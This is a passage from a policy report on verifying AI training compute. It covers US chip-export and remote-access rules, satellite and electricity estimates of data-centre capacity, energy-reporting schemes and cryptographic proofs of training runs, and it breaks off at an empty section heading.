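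According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer methods that need less communication between chips make it significantly more feasible to split a training run across several providers, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try. A provider might notice large transfers between its cluster and particular outside addresses, but it would struggle to tell whether the machines there were part of the same run without information from the other providers.

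Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a run among providers is a poor way to avoid a threshold set slightly above the compute of current models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and keep all of them from noticing. This argument is reasonable for a run of 10²⁷ operations and a threshold of 10²⁶, but much weaker for the EU's lower threshold, which the illustrative developer could avoid by using only four providers.

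## Chip export records and checks on data-centre customers

A regulator that suspects a developer of dividing a training run among several compute providers first needs to know which providers have enough chips. Chip sellers' records can help by showing who bought chips and where the chips went. Since 19 November 2026, US export law has also required sellers to find out who rents their chips once installed in a foreign data centre.

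### What shipment records show

US export law measures a chip's capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which a seller can add up across a shipment. An exporter applying for a licence to ship AI chips must state this total for each item, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

BIS's November rule adds a monthly report on some deliveries that need no licence. It generally requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (moving chips to a buyer or country that US law doesn't allow). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with separate exceptions. In the five countries, a supplier doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. But it must report these deliveries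 by the first business day of the following month. An article in the National Law Review (2026) lists what the report must contain:

- the parties and their ultimate parent companies;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and export classification;
- the TPP, quantity and date.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both state that the supplier must file these reports, although Jones Day's summary could be read to mean that the American recipient files them.

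Suppose a supplier delivers 16,000 H100 chips, enough for the illustrative run in earlier sections, to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The report would show 253 million TPP and the names of the subsidiary and its parent. An official could use it, like a cloud invoice, to calculate an upper limit on the compute for a given period, but couldn't tell how anyone used the chips. The report might list the first developer to rent the chips as an additional end user, but it wouldn't list the next one because it covers a single transaction.

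Each report also covers only new deliveries. To estimate how many chips a data centre has, BIS would have to add up many months of reports, include older deliveries and subtract chips that have since broken or moved. It gets no such reports about chips that go to countries such as Germany or Japan.

According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, while others stayed in local data centres, which rented them to Chinese companies over the internet. National trade figures can show that these countries import many chips, but not what happens to the chips afterwards.

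### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November rule is mainly about these rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore included.

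The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent the same capacity in Texas without affecting anyone's export licence. BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have produced some records of such rentals.

TPP is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition, so the definition amounts to:

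TPP = peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s × bits per number

The H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles but the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats in BIS's 2024 proposal for reporting clusters.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it, as would five racks of 72 B200s each. H100s with a combined rating of 12 million TPP have a peak 16-bit speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds:

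(3 × 10¹⁷) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, assuming the chips run for one year at 40% utilisation. The same chips would cross the threshold after about 13 months, or after ten months at 50% utilisation. If they used 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, they would cross it in a little over six months.

The US limit applies to capacity at a given time, while the EU threshold applies to an accumulated total. A customer can therefore exceed either one without exceeding the other:

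| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | FLOP at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | Above the US capacity limit? | Above the EU threshold, if used for one model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 for two years | 11.9 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 758 for one year | 12.0 million | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 1,500 for 30 days | 23.7 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 16,000 for 66 days | 253 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

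A list of customers above 12 million TPP would therefore be an unreliable way to identify developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would include many companies that never train a large model and could omit a developer that trains one using less computing capacity over a longer period. Adding the start and end dates of each rental would make the list more useful, because an official could then calculate an upper limit on each customer's total compute.

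BIS set the new limit to restrict what companies from the listed countries can do with American chips. The cluster limit in its 2024 proposal was meant to identify the largest American developers, and was about 133 times as high at 16-bit speed. WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. BIS never enforced that rule and has now repealed it.

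### Linked sites and indirect customers

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a data-centre company can't avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. If a company gave a Chinese customer 700 H100s in Malaysia and 700 in Thailand and ran them as one system, the customer would have access to 22 million TPP. If the sites operated separately, each would provide 11 million, which is under the limit.

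Almost every data centre has an internet connection, so a connection alone can't make two sites count as linked. Applying the definition requires knowing how the operator assigns jobs to its machines, which shipping documents and building plans don't show. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document the method they use.

The rule also covers some data centres that have no customers from a listed country. According to its preamble, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a data centre's customer is training AI models (the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence") for a company from a listed country, helping to train them, or providing that company with models. For example, a developer in Singapore with no Chinese owners might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, train a model and supply it to a bank in Shanghai. The data centre's accounts would list only the Singaporean developer,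 but if the chip supplier knew about the bank, it might still need a licence for its next delivery to the data centre.

To spot such a case, the data centre would need to know whom its customer works for and who receives the finished model. It may have to ask for this information in new contracts. That could provide some of what identity checks miss, but the information would still come from the customer.

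The limit also applies after delivery. If a data centre lawfully imports chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Whoever has the chips is responsible, even if another company imported them. Data centres therefore need a running total of the capacity available to customers from the listed countries. This total could be more useful to an investigator than the original shipping document because it would show changes in who uses the chips.

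The rule makes an exception for data centres that supply this capacity only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The company relying on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception doesn't cover software that also generates new content, so a data centre would have to be sure that the customer never used the same chips for a chatbot. This would be hard to tell from power or network measurements alone.

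### When a data centre won't answer

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, as export law defines the term. To discourage suppliers from avoiding questions, a note in the rule tells them to collect information about the foreign data centre's customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS's aim is to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

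If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before delivery or obtain a licence. A data centre that keeps its customers' names confidential for ordinary commercial reasons could therefore have as much trouble buying chips as one with a large Chinese customer.

According to Jones Day, the supplier must warn the recipient about the limit even when no licence is needed. The recipient then can't easily claim it didn't know that a later change of use would need a licence.

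The supplier's file helps with verification because it preserves what the data centre said before delivery. An investigator could later compare it with the data centre's invoices and network records. But the supplier usually can't see those documents, so a data centre that gave false but plausible answers could still get its chips.

Penalties for export violations are much heavier than those for a false compute report under the American rules described earlier. According to Mondaq, the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which would be $40 million for a $20 million shipment. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and the government can also ban a company from receiving American exports. The ban might be the strongest deterrent for a data-centre operator that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips.

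Under the rule, the Commerce Department may also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### What lawyers find unclear

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the rule is unclear about whether operators must add up the computing power used by separate customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, and together they have about 14.2 million. The supplier needs a licence for the next shipment only if the limit applies to their combined total.

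A limit per customer would require records that show whether the three companies share an owner, while a combined limit would depend mainly on records of where their parent companies have their headquarters. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027, to raise the method of adding up capacity.

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to companies from the listed countries has until 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day transition period, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. An application still pending on that date isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume". WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million limit, and Jones Day assume so in their summary, but a cautious data centre just below the limit might still apply for a licence.

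WilmerHale also note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift for a data centre. The main requirement applies when someone exports or transfers chips, or changes their use. A data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 may have done none of these since the rule took effect. Under the rule, a data centre without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could mean that it can keep its chips but can't buy more.

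Lawyers also differ over ownership. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the note on customer checks also covers control. Holland & Knight reads this as a broad view of who counts as the ultimate parent. A data centre may therefore have to record a Chinese investor who can influence a customer, even if the customer's parent company is based outside China.

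### Whether export law covers computing services

Exporting has traditionally meant sending goods, software or technical information to someone. A company that rents out chips in Malaysia sends its Chinese customer none of these, because the chips stay in Malaysia. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise, for this reason, that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. Critics can therefore argue that BIS has claimed a power it had asked Congress for.

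BIS can reply that the rule regulates the chips. Export law already restricted what recipients could do with advanced chips, and the new licence requirement applies when someone ships, transfers or changes the use of the hardware. The rule describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The policy argument is also strong, because a Chinese developer can train the same model on chips in Malaysia as in Shanghai. If the developer could rent unlimited access to chips it was barred from buying, the sales restrictions would mostly make training less convenient.

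This defence is more persuasive for future shipments than for what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says about the past. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this included exports to those companies' offices in other countries. The preamble to the 2023 rule goes further, stating that "for an entity" has always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a company from a listed country was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of its compute.

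This older test depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the new limit depends on how much computing power the customer can access. A Chinese customer renting 600 of a small data centre's 1,000 H100s would be its main user but would have access to only 9.5 million TPP. A customer renting 10,000 of 100,000 H100s would be far above the new limit without being the main user. A data centre applying both tests therefore needs to know its total capacity as well as how much each customer rents.

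BIS tells companies to report themselves voluntarily if they broke the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements "contestable", and the National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them. The dispute could affect how much the government learns about past training. A company that disclosed an old rental would probably have to describe the customer, the chips and the dates, but its lawyers might advise silence if they expected a court to reject BIS's interpretation. It is also unclear whether officials could use such a disclosure for AI oversight.

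### Chips sold to China

Some advanced chips can be exported to China legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for certain chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the agency now considers applications case by case, instead of automatically refusing them, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for case-by-case review.

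Pillsbury describes several conditions on chip exports to China and Macau. Total shipments of a product there can't exceed half the amount the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, but it may test only a sample that it chooses from each batch. The recipient also needs physical security and customer checks that prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. According to PolicyRisk, exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users with links to certain countries.

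In this case BIS accepts that a Chinese company will have the chips and wants to know who else might use them. Investigators could compare a list of intended users with the data centre's access logs. But the Chinese data centre would keep those logs, and BIS might find it hard to inspect them without the Chinese government's cooperation.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean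 police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

From Nvidia's records, the investigators could learn what it had sold to Megaspeed, and therefore what to look for during the inspections, but not whether servers had moved after delivery. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia. If someone gave a false destination, every later record copied from that declaration would contain the same error. A physical inspection could reveal it, but in this case the inspections came only after the Commerce Department had opened its investigation.

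Even if inspectors had found every server in Malaysia, they would still have needed to know who was using them. Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer could have trained a model on servers that were in the declared place. The November rule creates records about who uses the chips, while The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

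### Chip-location checks

The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require a way to locate exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, and Mondaq reported in October that the Senate's annual defence bill included a similar provision. In mid-November Congress was still considering proposals to track chips.

One possible way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Shanghai, if nobody had copied the chip's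 key to another machine.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the bill. The association argues that the bill's mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible, and that requiring them could reduce trust in American chips. Its members would have to build the mechanisms and sell the chips, so they know the technical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in avoiding the requirement. Trust could suffer even if the mechanisms worked, because foreign customers might not want chips that report to an American company or agency.

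With regular location checks, investigators could have learned sooner if Megaspeed's servers had left Malaysia. The checks wouldn't have detected Chinese customers using servers that stayed there, and they wouldn't show how much compute anyone used for training.

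## Electricity records, satellite images and other signs of computing

Confirming that a chip is where its owner declared it does not show whether it is training a model, serving users or standing idle. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Large data centres therefore need so much power and cooling equipment that it is visible in satellite images. A regulator can use these images to estimate how much computing a site could do, without information from the owner. Electricity meters can then show how much of that capacity the site used.

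### Where the evidence is

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image:

- cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building;
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel;
- a substation for the connection to the grid.

The electricity supplier's connection contract gives the maximum power the site can take. The supplier's meter readings are better evidence of activity, but suppliers don't normally publish them for individual customers. Local governments hold building, water and air-quality permits, and many in the United States put them online. A data centre there normally needs an air-quality permit because its generators pollute, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site. At the largest AI sites, however, the generators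 increasingly cover only part of peak demand, so an analyst who relied on the permit alone could underestimate the site's demand.

### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI often has to work from the cooling equipment. It identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates:

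IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the servers and network equipment. The formula includes an overhead because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha and estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

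Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should usually be between 71 and 140. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

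The database now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database had started a year earlier with 13 American sites and about 15% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Amazon's standard buildings are still a problem because they can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI also says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

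Other researchers can check the formulas, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Two analysts could therefore count different numbers of cooling units in the same picture.

### Colossus 2 over 16 months

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee:

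| Date | Main evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | None |
| September 2025 | Cooling for about 200 MW, but gas turbines not fully connected | None |
| October 2025 | Turbines connected | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | More cooling equipment, not yet complete | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | First new group of cooling units in operation | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and power for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

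In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 site had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite analysis found cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI had also been too optimistic, forecasting in November 2025 that the whole site would pass one gigawatt in February 2026. In April its estimate of the site's IT power was still only 490 megawatts.

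The June figure of 946 megawatts depends partly on SpaceX's own statements. Its stock-market filing describes three groups of chips that need about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts of server power, a total of 830. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 946. The images show when the equipment was in place and make the company's figures plausible, but the estimate from cooling alone was about 10% lower. A stock-market filing is still better evidence than a social media announcement, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing.

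According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 2 runs mainly on its own gas turbines and batteries, so an electricity supplier's records would be of little use there. The turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, so an investigator who searched only Tennessee's permits could miss them. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site, and a satellite image can't show how they divide the chips.

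### The power used by the illustrative run

Suppose each of the 16,000 H100 chips in the illustrative run draws 1.4 kilowatts on average, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. This is consistent with published figures for an older SpaceXAI site with many H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 megawatts of IT power for the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or 1.23 kilowatts each. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* gives about 300 megawatts for roughly 230,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts each.

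Epoch AI's figure doesn't include cooling. Multiplying it by 1.2 to 1.4 gives a capacity of about 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity, which would be 0.9 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The top of this range is reasonable for a training run that keeps its chips busy.

16,000 chips × 1.4 kW ≈ 22 MW

22.4 MW × 66 days × 24 hours ≈ 35 GWh

A meter reading of 35 gigawatt-hours would contradict some false claims. If the developer said that the site had only 4,000 chips, the reading would be too high, because that many chips would draw at most about 7 megawatts, less than a third of what the meter recorded. If the developer claimed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the reading would be too low, because the H100s could perform only 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, even at their peak 8-bit speed. Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity,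 but by Epoch AI's estimates the chips at Colossus 2 would raise this limit by only about 45%.

The reading is much weaker evidence against a developer that admits to having 16,000 chips but reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵. At the same utilisation, the smaller run would account for about 9 of the 35 gigawatt-hours. The developer could say that the rest was used to serve users or run experiments. The site's total doesn't separate training from other work, but a compute provider's readings for each job might help to test that explanation.

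A regulator might also not know the site exists. The run needs only 22 megawatts, so it could take place in a data centre well below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes more reliable.

### Reporting duties for energy and industrial policy

Governments have begun to require some of this information from data centres, though not to monitor AI training. The EU has collected annual reports since 2024 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would require similar reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a disclosure law on 12 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law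 on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

| | EU database | H.R. 9183 | Malaysian plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | At least 500 kW of IT equipment | AI sites above 50 MW, including connected groups | Data centres in Malaysia |
| Fields | Owner, operator, location, floor area, IT power, total and IT energy, water, heat reuse, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, data traffic | "Full range of environmental impacts" | Operator, location, electricity use, number of AI chips imported |
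| Who may see a site's data | The Commission and the member state concerned; the public sees only national and EU totals and averages | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the public, except for confidential commercial information | The Malaysian government, which has offered to confirm facts for US authorities |
| Returns so far | About 35% of estimated sites in the first year | None | None |

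*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants for the European Commission, counted returns to the EU database from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres. It had no usable returns from six member states. The compliance rate is uncertain because nobody knew how many of the 2,199 were large enough to have to report. Some national authorities were late, and some operators had technical problems or couldn't share their tenants' information.

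The returns also contained errors. Sites reported an average of about 17 megawatts of IT capacity, which would use roughly 150 gigawatt-hours in a year at full power, but their reported IT consumption averaged only 15.5 gigawatt-hours. The medians are more plausible and correspond to equipment running at nearly half its capacity. A few sites may have entered their capacity in the wrong unit, which the consultants suggest happened with another anomaly in the data.

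If the illustrative run took place in the EU, an official with access to the database would have few large sites to examine, since only 55 reporting sites had more than 10 megawatts of IT capacity. But each return gives a single energy total for the calendar year and isn't due until the following May. A site that drew 22.4 megawatts all year would report about 196 gigawatt-hours, and the official couldn't tell from that figure what happened during any particular 66 days. Operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for ten years, which would help an inspector check the total.

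The field for server capacity is also an imperfect measure of compute. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, recommended measuring ordinary servers and those with AI chips separately. It found that the duty to collect this information from tenants had "proved to be unworkable" for colocation operators, which rent out space and power to customers with their own servers. The regulation lets these operators gather tenants' figures anonymously, so an operator might know the total without knowing which tenant had the most computing capacity.

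The public will soon see a little more about individual sites. In September 2026 the Commission published rules for a sustainability label for each data centre, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The labels will rate energy and water efficiency but won't give a site's total electricity consumption, as InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) explains. Officials would need a legal basis to use the confidential returns for AI oversight.

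H.R. 9183, a US bill, would make more information public, but only about larger sites. A data centre with 28,000 H100s would fall below the bill's 50-megawatt limit even at 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At 40% utilisation, it could reach the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half months.

The penalties also look weak. If an operator didn't report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The bill doesn't set the size of the penalty. By late November 2026 it was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January 2027.

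Malaysia's plan is the only one of the three that would collect both chip numbers and electricity use. This would help with cases of suspected smuggling like Megaspeed's. An operator that had imported 16,000 H100s but whose data centre drew only 5 megawatts would have to explain whether the chips were idle, not yet installed or no longer there.

Malaysia's government has not settled the details. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia "will" put the duty into law, while *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the government is only considering a law. Johari later limited the declaration to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This limit would make it harder to compare declarations with electricity use, because a site could attribute unexplained consumption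 to chips it didn't have to declare. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

Requiring data centres to report their customers would be a larger change. Malaysian rules haven't required them to name their end users. Yet industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026). In November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their China-based customers. An analyst quoted by the newspaper said that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients, and suggested letting them report to the government confidentially.

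Officials would also need to know what a reported power figure measures. Johari put the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres at about 23.5 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). This is almost 17 times the industry's 1.4 gigawatts, and only 55 of the centres had begun operating. Johari also said that data centres would have to pay for power they reserve but don't use. That would give operators a reason to reserve less, and could make reservations a better guide to the power they expect to need.

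## Technical proofs that a reported training run took place

A meter reading can show that a site used enough electricity for a large training run, but the developer can still claim that most of it went to other work. To test that claim, a checker would have to examine the training, and developers rarely want to share their models or data. Several research groups are working on ways for a developer to prove that its account of a run is true without revealing either.

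Most of these methods use hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, but nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a checker the hash of a record, keep the record private, and show later that the record hasn't changed.

### Shavit's 2023 scheme

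Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules, such as a limit on training compute. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy and the chip keeps its hash. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot.
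2. The developer keeps a training record. It contains the data in the order used, the training settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the checker receives only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must supply a training record that accounts for each hash.
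4. The checker repeats selected segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The match is only approximate, because the same training gives slightly different results each time on ordinary hardware.

The last step runs on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer loads its record onto them, the chips test whether it matches the hashes, and the checker learns only whether the record passed.

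Snapshots and repeated segments detect different kinds of false report. Suppose the developer of the illustrative run, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, submits a record of only the first quarter of the run, which would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Repeating segments from that record would reveal nothing, because they are all genuine, but snapshots from the rest of the run would not match anything in the record.

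The developer could instead report all four quarters as separate runs, each below the threshold and starting where the last one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short number. The checker could then see that three of the four reported runs had started from a partly trained model.

### How many segments to check

If a share *q* of the segments is false and the checker picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately:

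1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 60 checks have a 95% chance. If only 1% are false, 60 checks have a 45% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks.

If the developer divided the illustrative run into 1,000 segments, 60 checks would repeat 6% of the training, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 960 H100 chips for 66 days. With 10,000 segments, the same number of checks would need only 96 chips for the same period. But the developer would then have to store 10,000 checkpoints. For a 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, each takes up about 800 gigabytes, so the total would be about 8 petabytes, plus the other information the checker needs to restart training from each point.

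Random checks can easily miss a single false segment. The developer could submit the first 250 of its 1,000 segments, followed by a false one that jumps straight to the finished model. Checking 60 of those 251 segments at random would find the false one only 24% of the time. A checker could find it more often by always testing the segments in which the weights change most.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises a false segment after rerunning it. The segment test comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling disputes over who trained a model. Other researchers have since constructed false records that pass the original test. Shavit considers his problem harder, because a developer hiding a violation can work from the true record and may be willing to spend more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

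He suggests that developers submit hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. The checker could also keep some of its tests secret. It isn't clear how developers could submit data hashes in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run.

### What other methods prove

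A model briefly fits text unusually well after training on it, and some methods for proving which data a developer used rely on this effect. A checkpoint should therefore best fit the text that the developer's training record places just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can pass this test even if the developer also trained it on undeclared data. This gap is serious for compute reporting because training on extra tokens uses extra compute.

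A second party can also check a training run by repeating part of it. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol for doing this when a customer pays a company to train a model. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training run, and the company is paid only if all of them pass. But the customer has to publish the initial model and the dataset, which a leading developer is unlikely to do.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure by showing mathematically, without revealing the secret inputs, that someone performed a calculation correctly. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some systems prove that every update to the weights followed from the declared data, while others prove only a property of the training or the finished model.

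In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer submits a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which makes the method practical for large models. For the same reason, the proof contains no information about how much compute the training took.

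Attestation means signing a statement about what happened. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a model's data and code, the type of chip used, and the start and end times. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can sign a false claim. In hardware attestation, the chip signs instead, using a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. If the chip also runs only approved system software, its logs could be very detailed evidence of what it did. But Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, so his scheme includes inspections for tampering.

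### Experiments so far

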